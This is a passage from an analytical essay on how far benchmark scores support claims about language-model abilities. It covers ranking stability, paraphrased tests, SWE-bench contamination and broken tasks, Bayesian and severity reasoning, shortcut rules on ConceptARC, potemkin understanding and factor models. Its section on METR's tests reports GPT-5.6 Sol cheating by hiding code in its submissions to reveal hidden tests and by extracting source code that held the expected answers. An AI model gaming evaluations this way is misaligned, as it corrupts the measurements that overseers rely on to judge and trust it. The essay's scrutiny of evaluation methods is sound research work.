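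On the rebuilt ImageNet, the models' accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 points. Since the drops differed by at most about 3 points, any two models whose original scores were further apart than that had to keep their order. The better models also tended to lose less, which made reversals even less likely.

The formula also implies that rankings should fail when a lead is tiny or when a change of test hurts some models much more than others. Language models are vulnerable to the second problem because each AI company chooses its own training data, whereas the ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same images. If one company has trained its model heavily on problems like those in the test, that model may lose 20 points when the test changes, while a rival loses only 5. Koyejo warns in *Compass and certificate* that this sort of preparation distorts rankings even though it isn't cheating.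 He calls the ImageNet result a proof that rankings *can* survive, not a general law about benchmarks.

Sühr and colleagues go further and say that rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data. They also dismiss specific accuracy figures as nearly meaningless, because small random fluctuations easily change them. But a drop of 11 points or more in every model is systematic rather than random, and researchers could learn what caused it.

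### Paraphrased questions and harder successors

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Paul tries to apply the distinction to language models. Paul predicts that rankings will hold when a new version of a test keeps the structure of the problems, and that scores will collapse when the structure changes.

For the first half, Paul reports a rank agreement of $\tau > 0.9$ across 264,761 paraphrased questions, so more than 95% of pairs of models kept their order. The data probably come from *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which gives the same total. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the rows in that paper's table add up to 264,760.

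Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave the originals and the paraphrases to 34 models, then drew 1,000 random mixtures of the different wordings and compared each model's typical score on the mixtures with its original score. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the mixtures, 5 stayed about the same and 1 improved. Models gave inconsistent answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed, depending on the benchmark. Yet the models' rankings stayed similar, with rank agreement above 0.9 on every benchmark.

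This contradicts the claim that rankings hold only among models with the same training data, since these models came from many different companies. But the overall ranking was easy to preserve because the models' average scores ranged from 87% down to 24%. Six models scored 24%, about what guessing would give with four options, and a change of wording was unlikely to put one of them above the leader. The top five were only about one point apart, so a high $\tau$ over the whole list is weak evidence that their order is stable.

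The drop in scores is also hard to interpret, because some paraphrases may have been worse questions than the originals. As evidence that the paraphrases were good, Lunardi and colleagues note that models gave more distinct answers as more versions of each question were added. But adding a version can never reduce the number of distinct answers, whether the paraphrases are good or bad, so the increase doesn't show that they were good. The researchers do plan manual checks.

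Paul gives two examples of how scores change on tests with a new structure. The score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. It fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the rankings stayed the same. In both SWE-bench tests, a model has to fix problems in real software.

A fall of 16 points is hardly a collapse, and it has more than one possible cause. Pro uses code that was not publicly available, to avoid contamination, but *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that its tasks are also deliberately longer and harder. When Pro came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on Verified. The gap has since narrowed a lot, as Paul's own figures show.

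The few newer models with published scores on both Verified and Pro rank in the same order on each. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, where the figures are self-reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on Verified and 69.2% on Pro, so Fable's lead grew from 6.4 points to 10.8. If Paul's figures belong to a third model, all three kept their order. Three models would keep their order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence.

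Some evidence also points the other way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes work by Yu and colleagues, who kept the SWE-bench problems but added stricter automatic checks of the models' solutions. This changed about 25% to 41% of the leaderboard rankings. The structure of the problems was the same, so by Paul's rule the rankings should have held. But the scoring had changed, and Freiesleben and Zezulka treat scoring as a separate condition for extrapolation. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites further work in which rankings of language models changed with the prompt format.

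Leading models' scores often differ by too little to rank the models reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compares the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the leading models with the standard error of a difference between two scores. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the gap is 1 point and the standard error is about 3.4, so the order of those models is mostly noise. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same analysis covered 60 widely used benchmarks and found that leading models' scores were bunched to a high or very high degree on 29 of them.

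The ImageNet result applies only partly to language models. When two models' scores are far apart and the new test favours neither, the better model usually stays ahead. For models with similar scores, the ranking may be no better supported than the absolute scores.

Paul's title also points to a problem that stability would not solve. A stable ranking shows that one model reliably does better than another on tasks of this kind, but concluding that it *reasons* better also requires showing that the tasks call for reasoning. The ranking could be perfectly stable even if every model used the same shortcut and some used it more effectively.

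### What 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 had shown

Paul's most dramatic figure is the fall from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores match published results for two different versions of Google's Gemini, so they probably don't show one model failing at a new test. The metric also changed, because ARC-AGI-2 counts solved puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 also rewards efficiency. Every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so it gave no meaningful ranking to compare with the earlier one.

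The best result ARC Prize reported at the launch in March 2026 was 0.37%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra got its 62.7% with the Standard harness in September.

These were new models, so their success doesn't show that the old ones had a hidden ability. The first score is still good evidence that the March models could not play these games efficiently under those conditions. It also suggests that success on ARC-AGI-2, which people had used to judge general reasoning, did not carry over to interactive games.

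Some readers might have wanted to conclude more, such as that language models had reached a limit. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar inference in their other case study, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers used data on more than 4,200 American families to try to predict how the children were doing at 15, including their school grades and whether the household was short of money. All 160 models they submitted did badly. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

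We can infer that such outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and the survey recorded the relevant facts. Later interviews turned up facts that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family, which helped to explain her unexpectedly good grades.

To infer a limit on language models from the 0.37% score, someone would have needed similar support. They would have had to show that the models tested at launch, with that harness, were close to the best the approach could produce. Nobody had shown this, and within six months it was clearly false.

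It is just as easy to read too much into the rise in the score. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* argues that benchmark scores can help rank models loosely but are a poor guide to the size of a gain in capability. An increase from 0.37% to 62.7% is about 170-fold, but it doesn't show that the models became 170 times better at working out unfamiliar rules. The models may have improved at one thing that many of the games require, such as keeping track of what they have already tried, and so become able to solve all of those games at once.

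How the newer models reached their scores also matters. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark is valid only for a particular system, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems that developers have optimised in different ways. A score of 60% is better evidence of a general ability to learn rules if the model has never practised such games than if it has practised thousands of similar ones. Testers could find out which case fits Astra better by building a new test, as Recht and colleagues did. New games from the same designers would check generalisation. Games from people who had never seen ARC-AGI-3, with a different look and different kinds of goal, would check whether the ability extends further.

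## Ruling out other explanations of a high score

A high score is evidence that a model has a capacity only to the extent that a model without it would be unlikely to score as well. For example, if a model that has practised thousands of similar games is just as likely to score 60% on ARC-AGI-3 as one that can work out unfamiliar rules, a score of 60% gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

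Before Pfungst put up a screen, Clever Hans's demonstrations could not establish whether the horse was adding or following cues, because he would have tapped out the same answers either way.

### Likelihood ratios

Let $C$ be the claim that a model has a capacity, and let $E$ be its high score. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of the score on the odds of $C$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

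The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a model does well on a reasoning test, and the only possible explanations are that it reasons or that it uses a shortcut. Before the test, the two seem equally likely. A model that reasons would get such a score with probability 0.9, and one that uses a shortcut with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability that the model reasons rises from 50% to only 60%.

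Now the tester writes a varied test that changes the features the shortcut depends on. A model that reasons passes it with probability 0.8, and a model that uses the shortcut passes with probability 0.05. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 16, so the odds that it reasons rise from 1.5 to 1 to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. The varied test is harder even for a model that reasons, but passing it is much better evidence of reasoning.

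We can multiply the ratios only if the two results are independent given each hypothesis. For example, once we know that a model uses the shortcut, its result on the first test must not help us predict its result on the second. Suppose a model passes five tests, and the probability of passing each is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under the other. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, and even odds become a probability of 88%. But if the tests share a format that makes a model of either kind pass all five or fail all five, the ratio for five passes is the same as for one, 0.9 to 0.6, and the probability stays at 60%.

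Dependence between the results weakens the evidence from the varied test less, as long as a model with the shortcut really passes that test only 5% of the time. Such a model can then pass both tests at most 5% of the time, while a model that reasons passes both at least $0.9 + 0.8 - 1 = 70\%$ of the time. Two passes are therefore at least 14 times as likely from a model that reasons, which makes the probability that the model reasons at least 93% if the two explanations were equally likely beforehand.

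A bigger danger is that 0.05 is wrong. If the tester changed only the names in the problems and the shortcut doesn't depend on names, a model that uses the shortcut might pass the new test 60% of the time. The probability that the model reasons would then rise only to 67%.

The model may also have found a way to fool the scoring program. Suppose that after the first test we think it 60% likely that the model reasons, 30% likely that it uses the shortcut and 10% likely that it cheats in this way. If cheating works as well as reasoning on the varied test, a pass raises the probability of reasoning to 83%, not 96%, and the probability of cheating to 14%. A test that rules out one wrong explanation can make another more likely, so testers need to consider each one separately.

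### Mayo's severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes her 1996 statement of it, in which a result is a severe test of a hypothesis to the extent that such a result would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives a later definition by Mayo and Aris Spanos. A hypothesis $H$ passes a severe test with data $x_0$ if:

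- $x_0$ agrees with $H$; and
- if $H$ were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees less well with $H$ than $x_0$ does.

The first test in the example would have exposed the shortcut only 40% of the time, so it wasn't severe. The varied test would have exposed it 95% of the time. Mayo's standard and the likelihood ratio lead to the same conclusion about each test.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten true-or-false questions right. If a model that understands the subject answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, this score is about 6.9 times as likely from such a model as from one that guesses. A guesser would get at least eight right about 5.5% of the time. Unlike the first figure, this one also counts scores of nine and ten, which did not occur.

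But suppose the tester had secretly planned to try up to five fresh sets of ten questions and stop at the first pass. A guesser would then have had about a 25% chance of passing at least one set. The model passed the first set, so the plan did not affect the data, and the likelihood ratio is still 6.9. For Mayo, the plan made the test less severe, because it gave a guesser more chances to pass.

Statisticians who accept the *Likelihood Principle* think the plan is irrelevant once the data are in. Mayo (2025) agrees with her critics that much of the long dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians is about this. (Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses, while frequentists judge a method by how often it would lead to errors.)

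Supporters of Mayo's severity standard and of likelihood ratios should both object if a company tries 20 prompts and publishes only the best score, since the best of 20 scores is likely to be high even for a weak model. Mayo's standard has the advantage of making testers ask how many attempts there were, or would have been, but likelihood ratios make it easier to combine results from different tests. Severity also has a technical problem, according to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, because it doesn't converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for calling a test severe rises too.

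To infer a capacity from a high score, testers have to estimate how likely a model without that capacity would be to score as well. They can't do this for "the model can't reason" in general, because there are too many ways to succeed without reasoning. Instead, they can test one rival explanation at a time by building a test that a model would probably fail if that explanation were correct, as Kalaitzidis's audit also recommends.

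### Contamination and broken problems in SWE-bench

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers can score well by recalling them, without having the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Software benchmarks are especially vulnerable because many of their problems come from public code, which may be in the model's training data.

SWE-bench uses problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden automated tests from the original project. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

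OpenAI then audited its own selection. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the described task.

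The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Since the engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, they had little chance of finding tests that accept bad fixes.

A pass on an almost impossible problem may be a sign of contamination, meaning that the model saw the solution during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. Suppose a skilled programmer who had never seen the fix would pass such a problem 2% of the time, and a model that had seen it would pass 60% of the time. A pass would then be 30 times as likely with exposure to the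 fix as with skill alone. The model might still be a good programmer, but this pass would not be evidence of that.

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. On the same 500 problems, Claude Fable 5's self-reported 95.0% would mean only 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. This doesn't prove contamination, because OpenAI calls these problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. But it makes the last ten points or so on this benchmark poor evidence of programming skill.

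OpenAI also tested directly for contamination by giving GPT-5 the problems and their original fixes, then having it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce an original fix, or exact details of a problem's description, for at least some problems. Gemini could do so from a problem's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and its prompts could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks.

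The probe is good evidence that these models were trained on some of the problems. OpenAI goes further and concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect this exposure. But it didn't publish how many problems each model had memorized or how much lower the scores would be without those problems, so readers can't tell how large the effect is.

One remedy is to use problems less likely to be in the training data, and OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, leading models had reached 80.3% on Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

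This time the audit also found tests so lenient that a model could pass them with an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, only about 66% of the tasks were sound, well below the top score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The broken tasks are another possible reason for the fall in scores from Verified to Pro, which Paul attributed to a change in the structure of the problems.

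Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that because companies hide their training data and full transcripts, nobody can refute the claim that a model reasons, so the claim fails the philosopher Karl Popper's test for science. This is too strong as a general claim, because a tester can write new problems after a model's training has finished, and a model that only remembers answers will fail them. Mossel's argument works better for a single scientific discovery, which nobody can rerun with fresh material. Unless the company opens its records, outsiders may never find out whether the model took the idea from an obscure paper.

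### Right answers from unintended rules

Fresh problems don't rule out shortcuts, since a shortcut may work on them too. To rule one out, a tester has to guess what it might be and design a control experiment.

In a lecture at NeurIPS 2025, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals. In one of her examples, a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. A "helper" pushed it up, and a "hinderer" pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help.

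In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper had pushed it up. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet from that scene instead. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each puppet half the time. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second team's scenes made it hard to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks exchanges like this are rare in AI, where researchers tend to report an accuracy figure and move on.

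Her own group tried to do better with ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Models usually receive the grids as tables of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 of these problems and asked them to state the rule in words as well as complete the grid. They also had the same kinds of answers from people, who had seen the grids as images. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

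In one puzzle, digits stand for colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, put them in order and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it relied on the numerical size of digits that were only labels for colours.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
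|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% |
| People | 73% | 7.3% |

(The models in this comparison had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code.)

The figure for people is uncertain because the team couldn't classify 18.8% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Among the rules it could classify, 8.9% were bad. If all the unclassified rules were bad too, the share would be about 26%, close to o3's. o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on 55% of all the problems, and people did so on somewhere between 54% and 68%. People probably did better, but the size of the gap depends on the unclassified rules.

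A model might also state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules probably reflect how the models got their answers. The rules also varied from run to run. When the team gave each model the same 48 problems three times, only a little over half of the problems received the same classification every time.

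The same method can show that a score understates a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often recognised the concept but then made mistakes such as getting the grid size wrong.

An unintended rule that fits every example isn't exactly an error, and the team doesn't call it one, but the important question is whether the model does worse when the rule stops working. In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", so that a model could no longer use the digits' size or order. On two older benchmarks of similar puzzles, GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The team suspects that training had made the model too dependent on digits, but long tables of punctuation may also simply be harder for it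 to read. In either case, the model kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1.

### Solving one grid and solving all ten

In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues followed up with newer models and 1,600 new puzzles, which they generated with a program and checked by hand. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few, so a rule that worked by luck on one grid would probably fail on another.

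The best of the eight large models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%.

The model must have partly solved many puzzles, because these figures rule out two simpler explanations. If, for each puzzle, it either applied the right rule perfectly or had no useful rule at all, it would solve all ten grids about as often as it solved at least one. If it had the same independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. It may have found rules that work on only some grids, or found the right rule but made slips when writing out the grid. Slips could account for much of this, since a model that draws each grid correctly 95% of the time completes all ten only 60% of the time.

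Another of their experiments suggests that wrong rules are part of the problem, at least for VARC, a small model they trained from scratch on the puzzles. VARC solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each, and for 58.3% when it had 24. Extra examples rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the model more to learn from, and a small model that learns only from these puzzles may be a poor guide to a large one.

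The large models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones. Contamination may explain the gap, because the original puzzles have been public since 2023. But the new puzzles differ in other ways. For example, they often show the result of a count as coloured stripes over the grid, which Mondorf and colleagues think may be harder. They didn't classify the rules that models state, so the figures of 19% to 28% for unintended or wrong rules still come only from 2025 models.

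### Potemkin understanding

People can also mistake a correct definition for understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test that works for people might not work for models.

They represent an *interpretation* of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

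$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

Any person who gets all the keystone questions right understands the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets them all right but misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others think any short poem is a haiku. Two poems are enough to identify everyone who misunderstands haikus, one with the pattern 5-8-5 and one short poem without any pattern. But a model might count a poem as a haiku only if it has the right syllables *and* a frog. It would correctly reject both poems, but it would also reject real haikus that don't have frogs.

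To look for such cases, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

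After correctly defining a concept, models got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They got about 72% of the recognition questions right. The reported "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for recognition is double the error rate, because guessing would get half of these questions wrong and the rate is scaled so that chance equals 1.

One objection that Mancoridis and colleagues answer is that giving a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding, even for a person. They therefore also required correct answers to several recognition questions before crediting a model with understanding, but models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on later questions.

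The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The study responds with examples of mistakes that it claims nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples are much weaker evidence than results from giving people the tasks. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. Without a human comparison, the study shows that a model's ability to define a concept is poor evidence that it can use it, but not that no person would make the same mistakes.

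The team's automatic measurements are harder to interpret. In one, a model writes and answers new questions about a concept, then grades its own answers. Disagreements between the answer and the grade give an average potemkin rate of 0.62, again after doubling. The team calls this a lower bound, but the measurement counts any inconsistency, even a careless slip, as a misunderstanding. In the other, a model produces an example or non-example of a concept and later judges whether it is an example.

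Models that did better on one of these measures tended to do worse on the other. Claude 3.5 had the lowest potemkin rate of the nine models on the first measure but the second-highest incoherence on the second. The correlation between the measures, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.5. With only nine models this is a rough estimate, but it does not support the idea that both measure one underlying defect. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

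### Cheating and three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also get a high score by attacking the scoring system. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, summarises a model's ability with a *50% time horizon*. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of 11 hours has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 11 hours.

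In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

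METR then had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails honestly in 6 and cheats successfully in 8. Its success rate could be 30%, 50% or 70%, and the choice has an even larger effect on the time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
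| Failure | 6 of 20 (30%) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 6 of 12 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 14 of 20 (70%) | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how often the model completes a task in the permitted way. But when a model cheats, we don't find out whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success means assuming the answer.

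Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating resembles Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that weren't real attempts at the task. This works well only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it can and can't do. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look better than it is. Here, the exclusion also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of nonstop work. METR had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

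METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Some of those scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

All three estimates also depend on METR having detected all the cheating. If it missed some, the model got credit for it in every row of the table. A better test would close the loopholes and run the same tasks again. If the model then solved them, its earlier cheating would have hidden a real ability. An attempt that is no evidence of ordinary programming ability may also be good evidence that a model can break into a badly protected system.

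### People use shortcuts too

One objection to all these tests is that people take shortcuts too. They recognise old exam questions, recite definitions they can't apply and get confused when someone rewords a familiar problem. If we still say that people can reason, it seems unfair to deny that a model that takes the same shortcuts can reason.

Beger and colleagues consider a version of this objection. People saw the ConceptARC puzzles as coloured images, so they couldn't have used the numerical values of the digits. Given the same tables of digits as the models, they might have found some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are questioning the assumption that a high score on these puzzles shows humanlike abstract reasoning, which is doubtful however people would have done.

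That reply is right that a weakness in people doesn't make a model's score better evidence, but the objection does matter when a model *fails* a variant. Suppose that 60% of people who can reason fail a certain variant, and that a model would fail it with probability 0.6 if it could reason and 0.95 if it used a shortcut. If we initially thought there was a 60% chance that the model reasons, its failure would lower that only to about 49%. Testers can't know how much a failure counts unless they also give the variant to people.

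Mitchell's lecture describes a study of letter-string puzzles, in which someone sees "abc" change to "abd" and has to make the same change to "pqrs". Mitchell and Martha Lewis invented alphabets with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models did substantially worse on the new ones. Those models are now old, but the design is still good because testing people showed that the variants were fair to those who had the skill.

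Whether a test is for people or models, success should be unlikely without the capacity. Meeting this standard may require different tests, because people and models can succeed without the capacity in different ways. Few people could memorise the fixes to 500 software problems, but a model might, so an exam made of old problems could be a severe test for a person and a weak one for a model.

Using a shortcut doesn't show that a model lacks the capacity being tested. Someone who can do long division will still divide 700 by 100 by crossing out zeros. Beger and colleagues ran o3 on the text version of the puzzles under four combinations of reasoning effort and tools, and it stated the intended rule at least once for 85.8% of the problems. The figure for people was 99.2%, though it pools several people's answers to each problem. So o3 could evidently have found the intended rule in many of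 the cases where it used an unintended one. To show that it couldn't, a tester would need puzzles whose examples fit only the intended rule.

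## What a whole suite of benchmarks measures

Companies usually publish scores on many benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many imperfect mathematics tests together should estimate mathematical ability better than one does, because their separate faults partly cancel. This works only for faults that the tests don't share. If all the tests have leaked into the training data, for example, their average score is too high.

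Combining tests also doesn't show what the combined number measures. Some people think one quantity explains all the scores, while others think a general capacity is the sum of parts that researchers can test separately. A suite of benchmarks seems to offer evidence for both claims.

### One factor behind many scores

The general factor *g* in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed it in 1904 to explain why schoolchildren's results in different subjects correlated. As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, explain, his method estimates a hidden factor that varies along with people's performance on specific tasks. Applied to language models, the equation is

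$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

This is the earlier measurement model for psychological tests without the baseline. Here $f$ is a model's level on the hidden, or latent, factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading of benchmark $i$ on it, and $e_i$ is everything that affects the score $x_i$ on that benchmark alone. If we put the scores and the factor on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings:

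$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

This is why reasoning and working memory correlated at 0.64 in the earlier example, where each correlated at 0.8 with training computation. A suite of 12 benchmarks has 66 pairwise correlations, and the equation has to reproduce all of them from 12 loadings. The equation could easily fail to do this, so people are tempted to treat a good fit as a discovery.

If every loading is positive, every correlation is too, and researchers usually do find that all the correlations are positive. Kearns examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and the lowest was 0.11. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic understanding. All 66 correlations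 were positive, with an average of 0.487. Kearns also describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found that a factor they called "Artificial General Ability" accounted for about 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores.

### Thomson's many small abilities

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 small abilities, such as knowing what a prime number is or remembering to carry a digit. They are independent, so a model that is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of these abilities, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on them.

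Test A uses 600 of the abilities and test B uses 500. Since B's are a random selection, about 60% of them, or 300, are also among A's. If the abilities all vary equally between models, the correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

$$r_{AB} = \frac{300}{\sqrt{600 \times 500}} \approx 0.55$$

More generally, if the tests use shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of all $N$ abilities, then

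$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i \times N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

This is the one-factor formula, with $\lambda_i = \sqrt{p_i}$. If we add tests that use 40% and 30% of the abilities, the six correlations among the four tests range from 0.35 to 0.55. Loadings of 0.77, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.55 reproduce all six, apart from chance variations in how much the tests overlap. A researcher who saw only the scores would find that one factor fits them almost perfectly.

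Any two tests in this example use many of the same abilities, but no single ability affects performance on all of them. If each of 19 tests used a random half of the 1,000 abilities, the expected number used by all 19 would be $1000/2^{19}$, or about 0.002.

In Thomson's example, the general factor does correspond to something, the total of all the small abilities a model has, and the estimated factor gets closer to that total as tests are added. But the total has no effect on a score beyond the effects of the small abilities. If a single real quantity were behind the scores, changing the model to increase it would raise every score in proportion to that test's loading on the factor. In Thomson's example, improving one small ability raises only the scores on tests that use it.

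Finding the same factor in two different suites doesn't settle whether one ability underlies both. Navasardyan and Davtyan extracted the main component of their 12 tests and found that it had a correlation of 0.95 with a general measure from nine tests that had nothing to do with robots or physical space. But if each of the 21 tests used a random half of Thomson's many abilities, the average of the first 12 would still have a correlation of about 0.91 with the average of the other nine.

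Real tests are not random selections. Navasardyan and Davtyan's suite included two tests that ask a model to point to a place in an image, and these had a correlation of 0.86, far above the average. Explaining clusters like this would require extra factors or a less random version of Thomson's example. He didn't intend the example as an accurate picture of the mind, and it didn't have to be accurate to show that a single factor can fit the results well even when no such factor exists.

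### Abilities that help one another

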